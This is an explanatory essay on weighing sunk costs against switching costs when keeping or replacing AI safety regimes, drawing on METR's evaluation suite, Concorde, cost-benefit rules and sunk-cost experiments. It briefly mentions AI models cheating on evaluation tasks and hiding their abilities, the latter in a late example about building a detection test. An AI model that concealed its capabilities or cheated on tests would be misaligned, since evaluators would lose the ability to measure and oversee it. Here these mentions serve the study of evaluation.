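# Sunk costs and switching costs in the decision to keep or replace an AI safety regime

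## Safety regimes, sunk costs and switching costs

An AI safety regime is a standing arrangement for managing the risks of artificial intelligence, such as a company's safety framework, a suite of tests, or a law and its regulator. Companies, evaluators and governments have put years of work and a lot of money into these regimes. Because AI changes quickly, they repeatedly have to decide whether to keep or replace them.

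In January 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, announced a switch from Vivaria, the testing software it had developed in-house in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source alternative from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Many other evaluators had already adopted Inspect. METR revised its tests at the same time. It updated 53 existing tasks, added 73 and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228 (METR 2026).

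The years that engineers spent on Vivaria are gone whether METR keeps it or drops it, so they are not a reason for either choice. If some of those engineers had objected that their work would go to waste, the objection would be mistaken if taken literally. But people who talk about wasted work often mean that a change would take away something the work produced, and METR did lose something of this kind when it switched. It had scores for 33 models under the old arrangement and produced new scores for only 14 of them. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some had been too far behind the leading models to matter much, and the oldest, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed significant changes to the software that lets a model use tools.

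The old and new scores also differ. Two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower than before, while GPT-5 scored 55% higher. An engineer who meant this by "waste" would have had a point, but the objection would have applied more to the new tasks than to Inspect. METR attributed most of the shift to the tasks and to chance variation between runs, and only a small share to the software. It judged the better tasks "worth this slight change in the quantity being estimated".

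### Three kinds of regime

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its models. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023 and describes the safeguards the company intends to apply as its models become more capable.

An evaluation suite is a fixed set of tests, with the software that runs them, for measuring what AI models can or will do. METR's suite consists mainly of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its method. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and records how long they take, though it has to estimate the time for some tasks. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a human expert needs. The agent's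 "time horizon" is the expert time at which the curve crosses 50%, so an agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours.

The remaining kind of safety regime is a law together with its regulator. One example is the European Union's AI Act, under which the European Commission's AI Office supervises the companies that supply general-purpose models.

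All three kinds of regime go out of date, but evaluation suites do so fastest. METR published its first time-horizon results in March 2025, using tasks that mostly took people eight hours or less. The January 2026 revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models passed almost every task. When a model fails few tasks, there is little evidence for estimating the upper end of the curve, and small choices by the analyst begin to affect the result. For example, METR (2026) reported in a March note that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

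METR revised the suite again in November, its second overhaul in under ten months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's newest results that month and warned that capabilities were getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones.

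Frameworks and laws change for a similar reason, though more slowly. Their drafters have to guess what future models will be like. Anthropic has revised its policy several times since 2023. The European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, before many of the Act's obligations took effect.

### Sunk costs and switching costs

A sunk cost is a past cost that no present choice can recover, such as the salaries METR paid to the people who wrote Vivaria. But if an evaluator could now sell its servers for half of what it paid, only the other half is sunk.

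A switching cost is a future cost that arises only if the present regime is replaced. The term comes from the economics of consumer markets. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traced such costs to investments that suit only a buyer's current seller and would have to be repeated with a new one. His examples include the trouble of closing one bank account and opening another, and the effort of learning a different computer program. An evaluator that changes its test software faces similar costs, because its staff have to learn the new system, rewrite tasks to run on it and check that the results still make sense.

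The same activity can therefore count as either a sunk cost or a switching cost. What METR spent on learning to use Vivaria is sunk, and what it would spend on learning to use Inspect is a switching cost. Learning the second system may take less work than learning the first because much of the skill carries over, or more because the organisation has since built hundreds of tasks around the first. What an organisation spent on the first system is therefore a poor guide to the cost of switching.

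Switching costs can be roughly estimated. METR says that running its suite on a model typically takes at least one to two weeks. Nineteen of its 33 models had no score on the revised suite. If all nineteen had still been available, testing them one at a time at that pace would have taken roughly four to nine months. METR could have shortened this by testing several at once, and it had little reason to retest models that were never near the frontier. The retesting time still counts as a switching cost because, in January 2026, METR had not yet spent it and could avoid it by leaving the suite alone. Evaluators also cannot yet hand the design of new tests to models. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to invent new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

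Some future costs are neither sunk costs nor switching costs. If an evaluator has signed a two-year lease on computing power and must pay whichever tests it runs, the remaining payments do not depend on the choice of tests. They can be left out of the comparison, just like past spending. If changing the tests meant ending the lease early, a fee for doing so would count.

### Letting bygones be bygones

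Economists say of sunk costs that "bygones are bygones". Past spending is the same under every option, so it cannot make one option better than another. The choice therefore depends on how the future costs and benefits of keeping the regime compare with those of replacing it.

The sunk-cost fallacy is giving weight to past spending itself, apart from anything it has left behind that affects the future. Experiments have found that people do this. But past spending often does leave something behind, such as a trained team or a run of scores that nobody could now reproduce. Someone who defends a regime because of these things is not committing the fallacy, even if they make the point by quoting what the regime cost.

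One way to tell sunk costs from switching costs is to suppose that METR had received Vivaria as a gift, with the same features, trained staff and archive of results. If the case for keeping it would be just as strong, that case rests on what METR has now; otherwise, it rests partly on the money already spent.

The stock example of the sunk cost fallacy, also called the "Concorde fallacy", is the supersonic airliner that Britain and France agreed to build in November 1962. Owen's *Concorde* (2002) gives an early estimate of £150–170 million for development and an eventual public cost of more than £1,700 million. By early 1974 a joint committee of British and French officials had concluded that the market had virtually disappeared. Money already spent was then no reason to continue. The relevant figures were the costs of finishing or stopping from that date and the return on each. Tony Benn,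 the British minister responsible, published costs for five options, beginning with immediate cancellation. In July the two governments agreed to complete the 16 production aircraft already in hand and build no more. Of these, 14 went to the two national airlines, in effect free.

Fear of penalties, as well as attachment to past spending, kept Britain in the project. A new Labour government tried to leave in October 1964, when far less of the money had been spent. Johnman and Lynch (2002) recount in *A Treaty too Far?* that it then discovered the agreement had the full force of an international treaty. Withdrawing might bring heavy penalties, and the argument within government was that cancelling would probably cost more than continuing. The treaty had no break clause, as a minister confirmed in Hansard (1973). By 1968 the Cabinet favoured immediate withdrawal, according to released papers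 that Kossoff (1999) reported in *Tony Benn tried to kill Concorde*, but ministers expected the International Court to make Britain pay damages to France. Britain never withdrew, so no court tested that expectation, and the lawyers may have overestimated the risk. But damages and a quarrel with France were future consequences of cancelling, so ministers who stayed in to avoid them were not committing the Concorde fallacy, even if they misjudged how serious they would be.

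Members of Parliament used both sorts of argument, sometimes together. On 18 November 1964 they questioned Roy Jenkins, then Minister of Aviation (Hansard, 1964). Mr Edelman warned that Britain would lose money and goodwill if it cancelled the project. Sir John Eden asked what cancellation would cost the industries that supplied equipment to it. Mr Hopkins asked Jenkins not to dismiss lightly "the great deal of good work which has been put into it". Only this appeal by Hopkins concerned the past, and he also raised the project's importance to managers and workers in Bristol, whose jobs were a future concern.

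### The usual reasons for keeping a regime

Defenders of AI safety regimes similarly mix reasons about the past with reasons about the future. The table sorts their most common reasons, with illustrative wording in the middle column.

| Reason | How a defender might put it | Past or future? |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | "We have put three years and millions of dollars into this." | Past. |
| Skills | "Our staff know how to run these tests and read the results." | Future: the cost of learning the replacement, and the mistakes made meanwhile. What the original training cost is past. |
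| Records | "We could no longer compare new models with old ones." | Future: the loss of comparisons that someone would have used. |
| Shared use | "Other companies and regulators rely on the same tests." | Future: the benefit depends on what the others go on using. |
| Trust | "We made a public promise, and people believed it." | The promise is past. Whether people will believe the next one is future. |
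| Legal reliance | "Firms have already paid to comply with this law." | The payments are past. Claims for compensation, and firms' readiness to prepare for the next law, are future. |

An entry marked "future" is worth estimating, though the estimate may be close to zero. Records have little value if nobody consults them, and little has to be relearned if a skill carries over to the new system. Some of these reasons can also favour leaving, as shared use did for METR. Klemperer describes goods that become more valuable to each user as more people adopt them. A common framework for running tests is plausibly one of them, since evaluators who use the same software can exchange tasks and check one another's results. METR had built Vivaria for itself, while Inspect already had many users.

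## Comparing keeping with replacing from today onward

An organisation adds up what its present regime and the proposed one would each bring from today onward, subtracts the switching cost from the proposed regime's total, and chooses the option with the higher total. The calculation should include every reason that concerns the future, such as scores that nobody could reproduce or software that other evaluators share.

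### The decision rule

Written out, the rule is to replace the old regime if

Σ Nₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ − K > Σ Oₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ

Both sums run over the years t = 1, 2 and so on up to T. The symbols have these meanings:

- Oₜ is the net benefit of the old regime in year t: the harm it prevents and anything else it is good for, minus the cost of running it that year.
- Nₜ is the net benefit of the new regime in year t.
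- K is the switching cost, including the cost of building the new regime.
- r is the discount rate, which makes later benefits count for less than earlier ones.
- T is the horizon, the number of years for which the choice will make a difference.

Oₜ, Nₜ and K all depend on the tools, trained people and records that exist today, and on what other people now expect.

The rule above is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Each side is a "net present value", meaning discounted benefits minus discounted costs, and K is one of the new regime's costs. *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (Office of Management and Budget, 1992) made net present value the standard test of a US federal programme. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) revoked a 2023 version and put the 1992 text back in force.

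Discounting reflects a general preference for having benefits sooner. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, uses a rate of 3.5% a year for the first 30 years. At that rate, a benefit of £1,000 five years from now counts as £842 today. The American circular's base rate is 7%. The British rate is 1.5% for effects on life and health, which may be most of what a safety regime is for.

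The time horizon usually matters more. The UK government's default horizon for regulations is ten years, which might suit a law such as the AI Act but would be too long for METR's suite, which METR overhauled twice in under ten months.

Both governments tell their officials to count costs and benefits to society as a whole, not only those to the public budget. A company or an evaluator may count only its own costs and benefits, which can lead to a different result. For example, if an evaluator pays its computing supplier a fee for ending a lease early, the fee is a cost to the evaluator but an equal gain to the supplier, so the payment itself is not a cost to society.

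### How the past enters the comparison

The rule does not include past spending, which can affect the result only through the present state. Two evaluators with the same tools, staff, archives and reputation should therefore make the same choice, even if one spent ten years building its suite and the other inherited it.

Past benefits, like past costs, should be left out of the comparison. The Office of Management and Budget says that "sunk costs and realized benefits should be ignored." If a safety framework led a company to delay a dangerous release last year, that benefit is the same whether the company now keeps the framework or drops it. The delay is still evidence that the framework would work again, and the office allows analysts to use past experience to estimate future benefits.

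Past spending can matter by changing the present state, as half-finished projects show. The Project Management Institute's *The sunk-cost dilemma* gives a rule of thumb that a project more than 60 or 70% of the way through its life cycle is nearly always worth finishing, because most of the cost is in the past while much of the benefit is still to come. Suppose a regulator has spent $7m on a testing centre, needs another $3m to finish it, and now expects it to be worth only $5m. The regulator should finish, since it would be paying $3m for something worth $5m, although the project as a whole will lose money. If finishing would cost another $6m, the regulator should stop, even though it has spent the same $7m.

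### The invariance test

A sunk-cost reason is one that becomes weaker or stronger when the price paid for the regime changes but the present state does not. We can test a reason by imagining that the regime had been a gift, as with Vivaria in the previous section, and then that it had cost ten times as much.

Suppose an evaluator's staff can tell from the old suite's results when a model has cheated on a task. This skill passes the test, because they would be just as good at it if the suite had been free. Book value, the value an asset still has in an organisation's accounts, fails the test. A finance director who objects to writing off $6m would presumably object more to writing off $60m, but the higher figure would not make the suite more useful. NPTEL's *Module 4*, part of an Indian engineering course, treats the excess of an asset's book value over its market value as a sunk cost and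 leaves it out of the decision.

The test can mislead if the present state changes along with the price. Someone who hears that a suite cost ten times as much may assume that its tests are better, but the test holds the suite's quality fixed, so the higher price cannot be a sign of better tests. Past payments can also create present entitlements. NPTEL notes that a firm may count the loss on an old asset when it calculates its income tax, and a higher purchase price would usually mean a larger loss to claim. The test should hold this future tax saving fixed too, because the entitlement to it is part of the present state.

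### An example with two evaluation suites

An evaluator has spent $6m building a suite that now brings a net benefit of $3m a year. A new suite would bring $4.5m a year. It would cost $3m to build, plus $1m for migration work such as converting old tasks and retraining staff, so the switching cost K is $4m. This example ignores discounting and assumes that neither suite will be worth anything after the horizon.

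Over two years, keeping the old suite yields $6m. Switching yields $9m minus the $4m switching cost, or $5m, so the evaluator should keep what it has. Over four years, keeping yields $12m and switching yields $14m after the switching cost, so the evaluator should replace the suite. The two options are equal at two years and eight months, when the extra $1.5m a year has paid back the $4m. None of these sums includes the $6m that the evaluator already spent on the old suite.

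Discounting would make little difference to the choice here. Over four years, it reduces the advantage of switching from $2m to about $1.5m at the British rate of 3.5%, and to about $1.1m at the American rate of 7%.

A change in the yearly benefits could matter much more. If models learned to pass the old tests, so that the old suite's benefit fell from $3m in the first year to $1m in the second, keeping it for two years would yield only $4m. The evaluator should then switch even with two years left, provided the new suite held its value.

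### The range of inertia

People who want to replace a regime often ask, "Would we adopt this today?" This question can give the wrong answer, even though it seems to remove the influence of past spending. The table shows the net yield of each choice in the example, in millions of dollars, for an evaluator that already has the old suite and for one starting from nothing.

| Years to run | Has the old suite: keep it | Has the old suite: switch | Starts from nothing: old suite | Starts from nothing: new suite |
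|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | −3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 9.5 | 3 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 14 | 6 | 15 |

A newcomer would have to pay $6m to build the old suite but only $3m for the new one, since it has nothing to migrate. With two years to run, the new suite would yield a net $6m and the old one nothing, so the newcomer should choose the new suite. An evaluator that already has the old suite should still keep it. Asking whether it would adopt the old suite today includes a building cost it no longer faces and leaves out the cost of migrating to the new one.

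The range of inertia is the set of cases in which it is right to keep an existing regime but would be wrong to adopt the same regime from scratch. In the example, this range covers every horizon shorter than two years and eight months.

The costs determine the limits of the range of inertia. Let G be the total extra benefit of the new regime over the horizon, before building and migration costs. In the example, G is $1.5m times the number of years. A newcomer choosing between the regimes should prefer the old one only if G is less than the cost of building the new regime minus the cost of building the old one, which is $3m − $6m, or −$3m. An organisation that already has the old regime should keep it as long as G is less than the cost of building the new one plus the cost of migrating, which is $3m + $1m, or $4m. The range of inertia therefore runs from −$3m to $4m, and its width, $7m, equals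 the cost of building the old regime today plus the cost of migrating.

The $6m in this calculation is what a newcomer would have to pay now, which may be very different from what the current owner paid. If the owner had received the suite free, the range would be just as wide. If new tools made the old suite cheap to rebuild, the range would shrink, because newcomers would have less reason to avoid the old suite. The owner's choice would be the same in both cases.

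*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) describes a similar asymmetry between suppliers, citing Oliver Williamson's idea of a "fundamental transformation". A supplier that wins the initial contest for a customer then has an advantage over its rivals, because it owns or controls assets specific to that relationship. A rival can still overcome this advantage with a good enough offer, and Farrell and Klemperer note that "lock-in is seldom absolute". In the two-suite example, the new suite overcomes the old suite's advantage if there are three years to run.

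Engineers who study when to replace machinery frame the question better. In *IE 347 Week 12*, a university lecture, Duran takes the viewpoint of an outside consultant who owns neither the old machine nor the new one. The consultant values the old machine at its current market price. If nobody would buy the old suite, the consultant values it at zero, not at the $6m a newcomer would have to spend. For a two-year horizon, a consultant who also counts the cost of migration would advise keeping the old suite.

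"Would we adopt this today?" is a useful prompt, since people may favour an arrangement merely because it is already in place. Bostrom and Ord's *The Reversal Test* (2006) aims to eliminate this tendency, known as status quo bias, from applied ethics. An organisation that would not adopt its present regime today should be able to say which switching costs justify keeping it, and roughly how large they are. If those costs are smaller than the gain from the new regime, it should switch.

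### Mistakes in counting

Resources that are useful outside the regime are easy to count twice. The UK government tells officials to consider what else they could do with things they have already paid for, such as selling them. Suppose the evaluator could sell the old suite's servers for $500,000 if it switched, and that they would be worthless in two years. It can add the $500,000 to the yield from switching, which makes the two-year totals $6m for keeping and $5.5m for switching. Or it can subtract the $500,000 from the yield from keeping, which makes them $5.5m and $5m. King Saud University's *Principles of Engineering Economic Analysis* explains that the two methods always lead to the same recommendation if applied correctly. Adhikari, who teaches engineering in Kathmandu, warns that an analyst cannot use both at once. Here, that would make both totals $5.5m, even though keeping is better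 by $500,000.

Analysts can also count switching costs twice. The evaluator has already included $1m for migration in K. If it also lowers the new suite's first-year benefit by $1m because staff will be busy migrating, it counts the same work twice. With three years to run, switching should yield $9.5m and keeping $9m. The double-counting reduces the figure for switching to $8.5m, so keeping wrongly appears better. Similarly, if the old suite's $3m yearly benefit already includes the value of using its records to compare new models with earlier ones, adding the loss of those comparisons to K would count it twice.

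Another mistake is to treat a skill as lost when it would carry over. Suppose the $1m for migration includes $600,000 for retraining, but the staff turn out to need none because writing tasks and checking results work much the same way in the new suite. K is then $3.4m. With two and a half years to run, keeping yields $7.5m, while switching yields $7.85m instead of $7.25m. An evaluator that included the $600,000 would wrongly keep the old suite.

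People who have learned to be wary of sunk costs sometimes make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real switching cost as sunk. For example, a manager may leave out the cost of retraining staff because the money spent on their original training is gone. If the evaluator needs the full $1m for migration but leaves it out, switching appears to yield $8.25m over two and a half years. It would actually yield $7.25m, which is less than the $7.5m from keeping.

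The figures for a new regime are also likely to be too favourable, because nobody has yet run it. The UK government requires officials to correct for this "optimism bias" by raising their estimates of cost and time and lowering those of benefits, preferably based on past errors in similar projects. If the new suite arrives a year late and the evaluator uses the old one in the meantime, switching yields $12.5m over four years, and its advantage over keeping falls from $2m to $0.5m.

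### When safety benefits are hard to value

The example assumes the evaluator knows what each suite is worth. Most of the benefit of a real safety regime is the harm it prevents, and it is hard to tell how much harm would have happened without it. The UK government gives national security as an example of a benefit that officials generally cannot express in money.

Break-even analysis avoids the need to value the benefit directly. The analyst works out how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost, then judges whether it is likely to be that large. The NRC, the US nuclear safety regulator, illustrates the method with a rule that would cost $105m a year and reduce water pollution. The analyst only has to judge whether cleaner rivers are worth more than $105m a year.

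In 2014 the US Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in all vehicles sold after 2018. It estimated the cost at $546m to $620m and the benefits it could quantify at $265m to $396m. In *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein (2014) puts the shortfall at $200m or more on most reasonable assumptions. The department went ahead because of benefits it had not quantified. Many of those at risk were very young children, some of whom might be run over by their own parents, and the cameras would also make parking easier. The break-even question is whether these benefits were worth at least $200m.

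An evaluator choosing between two safety regimes usually doesn't know how much they differ in risk. Suppose the old and new suites cost the same to run, so that only safety and the $4m switching cost, K, matter. Let H be the cost of a disaster, and let Δp be how much less likely that disaster would be over the whole horizon, in percentage points, under the new suite than under the old one. Ignoring discounting, the evaluator should switch if Δp × H > K, which means Δp > K/H.

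To estimate H, analysts need a value for reducing the risk of death. They usually start from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. In an example from Sunstein, people will each pay $90 to eliminate a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, so 100,000 of them would together pay $9m to prevent one expected death. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses about $10m, in line with American policy. On that basis, the $4m switching cost is less than half the value of preventing one expected death.

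A disaster that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion in deaths alone. The break-even value of Δp is $4m divided by $10 trillion, or 1 in 2.5 million. If the switch cost a thousand times as much, $4bn, the break-even value would be 1 in 2,500. Even an expensive switch is therefore worthwhile if it slightly reduces the risk of a disaster this large.

Economists who have studied AI risk reach similarly large sums. Jones calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the scenarios he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk can be justified without placing any value on future generations. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title refers to the probability that AI will destroy humanity, finds that a planner acting for society as a whole would give up at least 10% of consumption every year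 to avoid a risk of about 1%. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without any special concern for the distant future.

These results concern the value of reducing the risk, and Jones notes that how much to spend depends on how well the spending works. They do not imply that any particular new regime is better than the one it would replace. To judge that, an analyst has to estimate Δp, and a break-even figure helps little if nobody can tell whether the true Δp is above or below it.

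Sunstein proposes ways to make the judgment less arbitrary. Analysts can look for upper and lower bounds, or compare the case with one that already has an accepted value. If neither is possible, they can state what information is missing and under what conditions the benefits would justify the costs. He calls this "conditional justification".

An evaluator could apply this to the two suites by breaking Δp into steps. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that, during the horizon, a developer will build a model that would cause the million-death disaster if no one gave warning, and that a warning would have a one in four chance of preventing it. To reach the break-even figure of 1 in 2.5 million, the new suite would need to raise the chance of detecting such a model by 0.16 percentage points. The evaluator could look for evidence of an improvement that large by running both suites on models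 it knows to be dangerous. But if developers would ignore the warning, better detection would not prevent the disaster.

Officials often summarise uncertainty with a range of likely outcomes, which can leave out the rare disasters that matter here. One common figure is the P90, the level that costs should exceed only one time in ten. A disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance would normally not change the P90. The UK government warns that such measures often miss rare and extreme outcomes, and tells officials to consider those as well.

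The answer also depends on whose losses count. If a company would be bankrupt after losing $100bn, and so could lose no more than that, a $4m switch would break even for the company if it reduced the probability of the loss by 1 in 25,000. For society, facing a $10 trillion loss, a reduction of 1 in 2.5 million would be enough. A company that considers only its own losses may therefore reject a change that would benefit everyone else.

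A very large H increases both the expected gain if the new regime is better and the expected loss if it is worse, so it does not always favour switching. Suppose the new suite has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of disaster by 1 in 100,000, but a 40% chance of raising it by 2 in 100,000, perhaps because it omits an important test. On average, it raises the risk by 0.2 in 100,000. With a harm of $10 trillion, that is an expected loss of $20m, five times the cost of the switch. Evaluators may be able to reduce this uncertainty by waiting or running a trial.

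Switching can also create risk. Suppose a new regime would lower the yearly risk by 1 in 100,000, but for three months during the changeover neither regime works properly and the risk runs at an extra 1 in 10,000 a year. Those three months add 2.5 in 100,000 to the risk, which the new regime would take two and a half years to offset. An organisation can avoid most of this gap by keeping the old regime going until the new one works. The cost of running both then becomes part of K.

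## When past spending is treated as a reason in itself

The decision rule leaves out what an organisation has already spent on its present regime, but many people find past spending hard to ignore. Psychologists have studied this tendency since the 1970s under two names. The "sunk-cost effect" is a greater readiness to continue something after putting money, time or effort into it. "Escalation of commitment" is persistence with an earlier choice that is going badly. Researchers still dispute how strong the tendency is and whether it is always a mistake.

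### Theatre tickets, aircraft and printing presses

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) tested the effect with real purchases. The first 60 people to buy a season ticket at the Ohio University Theater paid $15, $13 or $8, assigned at random. The researchers excluded six people who had come as couples and counted the ticket stubs of the other 54. Over the first five plays, those who had paid the full $15 used 4.11 tickets on average, while the two discounted groups used 3.32 and 3.29. Everyone held the same tickets, so the price should no longer have mattered. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

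Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the early difference only just reached statistical significance. In a larger field experiment, Nava Ashraf and colleagues (2010) sold a water purifier to households in Zambia at different prices, and households that paid more did not use it more.

The best-known result comes from a questionnaire in which Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running a company that had put $10m into a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, a rival started selling a similar plane that was faster and much cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 said the company should spend the last 10% of the research funds to finish its own plane. Other students read that the company had spent nothing so far and that an employee had suggested using its last $1m to develop such a plane. Only 10 of 60 agreed, and the result was the same when the proposed plane cost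 $10m.

These comparisons do not cleanly isolate the effect of past spending. Students in the first group could finish a $10m plane for about $1m, a better bargain than either of the other groups had. The invariance test requires a company that received the unfinished plane as a gift, but no version of the questionnaire described one. The rival's superior plane was meant to make the project worthless, but students still gave the project some chance of financial success, an average of 41% among those who read about the half-finished project and 34% among the others.

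Arkes and Blumer took the higher figure as a sign that past investment inflates people's forecasts. If so, past spending could distort a review of a safety regime even when nobody mentions it, because the people who built the regime usually supply the review's estimates of what the regime will achieve.

Another of their questions is closer to the choice between keeping and replacing a regime. Students imagined owning a printing company that had just spent $200,000 on either delivery trucks or a new printing press. A week later, a bankrupt competitor offers them a computerised press for $10,000. It works 50% faster than their current press at about half the running cost, and they cannot sell their current press. Of the students who had bought trucks, 49 of 64 would take the offer, compared with only 43 of the 81 who had just bought a press. Some who refused explained that they already had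 a good new press that had cost a lot of money.

People may also take a high price as a sign of quality. In one question, 61 students were asked to imagine that they had paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for a trip to Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more, and then found that both were on the same weekend. Of these students, 33 chose Michigan. But when 86 other students imagined winning a free choice between the Michigan trip, worth $100, and the Wisconsin trip, worth $50, 44 also chose Michigan. They had paid nothing, so sunk costs cannot explain their choice.

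About a third of students chose the $100 ski trip whether or not they had studied economics, including in a class that had covered sunk costs that term.

Across about a hundred effects that researchers had measured by 2013, past spending shifted choices by an average of roughly half a standard deviation, a moderate amount. The effect faded over time when people had paid to use something, such as a theatre seat, but grew over time when they were deciding whether to put more into a project. Money already spent also seems to influence people more than time already spent. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, repeated earlier experiments with 821 Americans and again found a difference between time and money in the first experiment. A budget already spent may therefore be harder to ignore than several years of staff time.

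### Responsibility for a failing choice

Research on escalation in organisations builds on an experiment Barry Staw published in 1976 with 240 business students at the University of Illinois. Some students chose which of a company's two divisions would receive $10m, and the others read that a financial officer had already chosen. All of them then saw five years of results, in which the funded division did well for half the students and badly for the other half, and divided another $20m between the divisions. Students gave the funded division the most when it had done badly and they had chosen it themselves. Staw concluded that they were trying to justify their first decision.

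*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 400 people recruited online. The table shows how much of the $20m they gave, on average, to the division that had received the first $10m.

| Who made the first choice | After good results | After bad results |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | $11.49m | $8.41m |
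| Another financial officer | $9.02m | $6.99m |

People did favour a division they had chosen themselves, by $2.47m after good results and $1.42m after bad ones. But they gave a division less after bad results, whether or not they had chosen it, and they gave a failing division less than half of the new money. This looks more like general loyalty to one's own choices than a special urge to rescue them when they fail.

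In a Polish version of the experiment, *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) tested 365 people and detected no effect of responsibility at all. Participants gave more money to the division that was doing better. The effect may have been absent because the researchers left out a step in which Staw had asked the responsible students to justify their first choice in writing. Having to defend a decision may be part of what commits people to it. If so, the effect should be stronger in public life, where ministers and executives often have to defend their decisions. Neither experiment tested this.

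### Organisations as distinct from individuals

Nearly all of these participants were individuals imagining that they ran a firm. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* points out that most escalation experiments use hypothetical scenarios, and that almost none test personal responsibility with real consequences. Using hypothetical scenarios may matter a good deal, because in an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), cited by Białek and colleagues, the same people showed the usual effect in written scenarios and the opposite effect in a task that measured their behaviour.

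Organisations persist with failing projects, as Britain and France did with Concorde, but they may do so for reasons that no individual in a laboratory has. In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) pooled more than three decades of research on why people escalate their commitment to failing projects. The online essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* draws on this meta-analysis to argue that escalation is several different behaviours, some more rational than others. People may be protecting their image, serving their own interests at their employer's expense, or lacking information or alternatives. Sleesman and colleagues also criticised researchers for neglecting social and structural causes in favour of psychological ones.

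In an organisation, the people who decide to continue are often not the people who pay. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* suggests that Concorde survived because at each stage a coalition of politicians and officials had an interest in continuing. The government as a whole was losing money but the coalition's members were not, so telling them about the sunk-cost fallacy would have changed little.

People who want a project for other reasons can also use past spending to argue for it. In November 1981 the US Congress was reviewing the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project on which the government had spent $1.1 billion. Senator Denton said that stopping it would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Arkes and Blumer, who quote him, allow that the canal's supporters may have had other motives, but infer that the senators chose this argument because they expected it to persuade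 people.

Some promoters plan for this. The same paper quotes an unnamed nuclear industry executive who wanted to get more plants under construction before opponents noticed. Once a million tons of steel and concrete were in the ground, he said, "no one in their right mind will stop us." A supporter of a new AI law or testing centre could use the same tactic by spending quickly in the first year. Some of this spending may buy a real asset, such as a nearly finished building, which the decision rule would count. The rest would discourage cancellation only among people who are reluctant to waste money.

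The experiments give good reason to check a review for sunk-cost thinking, but they do not show how much of an organisation's persistence comes from it. To find out, a reviewer would have to look at who gains if the regime continues and what those people know about its prospects.

### Past spending as evidence

The economists Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that giving weight to past investment is often rational, because the amount already spent can be evidence of how much remains to be spent. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes their argument at length.

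Suppose nobody knows in advance what a project will cost to complete. Let F(x) be the chance that it will be complete by the time spending reaches x dollars, and f(x) the rate at which that chance rises with each extra dollar. The hazard rate is

h(x) = f(x) / (1 − F(x))

This is the chance, per extra dollar, that the project will be finished now, given that the first x dollars did not finish it. If the finished project would be worth V, a little more spending pays for itself when h(x) × V > 1. How past spending affects the choice depends on how h changes as x grows:

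- If the hazard rate rises, the project gets closer to success as spending grows, so past spending favours continuing. It may even be worth paying for steps that do not pay for themselves, because they lead to better ones.
- If the hazard rate falls, each failure suggests that the project is harder than it seemed, so past spending favours stopping.
- If the hazard rate is constant, past spending carries no information about what remains. McAfee and his co-authors call this a "rather special case".

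An evaluator might want a new test for whether a model is hiding its abilities. Similar tests have taken between one and five rounds of work, each number equally often. A round costs $1m and a working test would be worth $2.5m. At the start, the evaluator should expect to need three rounds, costing $3m, so it should not begin. But if two rounds have already failed, the test will need one, two or three more. The expected remaining cost is then $2m, so the evaluator should continue.

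Now suppose that nobody has ever built such a test and there is an even chance that it is impossible. If it is possible, each round has a one in two chance of success. The next round's chance of success is then 1 in 4 at the start, 1 in 6 after one failure and 1 in 10 after two. If a working test would be worth $8m, the next round is worth $2m at the start, $1.33m after one failure and $0.8m after two. At $1m a round, the evaluator should begin, try again after one failure, and stop after the second. In the previous example, it should continue after spending the same $2m without success.

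The argument is sound, but past spending serves in it only as evidence, not as a reason in itself. The forecast depends on how many rounds the evaluator has tried, so it would be the same if a donor had paid for both rounds. Better evidence can also make the spending redundant. If engineers can inspect the half-built test and say what is missing, the amount spent adds no information, just as students who already knew the radar-proof plane was 90% complete didn't need to infer that from the budget.

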